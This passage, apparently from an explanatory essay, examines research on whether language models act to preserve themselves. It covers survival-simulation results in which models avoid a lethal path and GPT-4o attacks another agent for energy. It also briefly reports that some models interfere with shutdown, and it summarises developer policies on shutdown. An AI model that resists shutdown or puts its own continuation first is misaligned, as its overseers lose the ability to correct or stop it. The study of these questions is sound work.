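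| Model | Followed the task, safe path | Followed the task, lethal path |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many trials these figures are based on. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, as they would be with six trials per condition. A fall from 100% to 33.3% would then mean two successes instead of six. GPT-4o-mini often failed even on the safe path, so its result is weak evidence of the danger's effect.

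Avoiding the poison may also have been a sensible reading of the task. The three models that always followed the instruction advanced only 6.7 squares north on average on the lethal path, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe one, so they may have died before reaching the treasure. An agent that expects to die on the way has no reason to set out, even if it wants only the treasure.

In another of their experiments, two agents had little energy left to live on and could share it or attack each other. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling it that it was a player in a simulation game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with either prompt.

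The lethal path comes closest to passing the test of use, because a warning about death changed what four or five of the models did. But the warning was about the death of a character in the simulation. The language model would keep running whatever happened to that character, and may have been predicting how a person or a creature in a story would behave. Researchers have also reported that some language models interfere with attempts to shut them down.

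### What developers tell their models about shutdown

Developers use documents in training that describe how they want their models to regard shutdown. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* forbids the company's models to adopt self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude not to undermine the ability of the people responsible for it to correct, retrain or shut it down. Claude may object openly, but it should not resist through deception, sabotage or attempts to escape. The constitution also encourages Claude to consider what memory and continuity mean for an entity like itself, without assuming that its situation mirrors a human's.

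In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) of every publicly released Claude model for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview a model before retiring it and record any preferences the model has about future models, though it does not promise to act on them. Under this policy, retirement is a termination that people could later undo, so a Claude model that describes its retirement as certain and permanent deletion would be making a checkable error about itself.

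Such training could also explain the calm replies that Mao collected, since a model could learn to write calmly about shutdown in the same way that Qwen3-4B learned to write anxiously about it. To find out whether a model uses what it has learned about its retirement, researchers could give it a long project and tell it either that its weights and notes will survive or that its operators will delete both. A model that plans with this information should leave better instructions for a successor when it expects deletion, provided it has some way to pass those instructions on.
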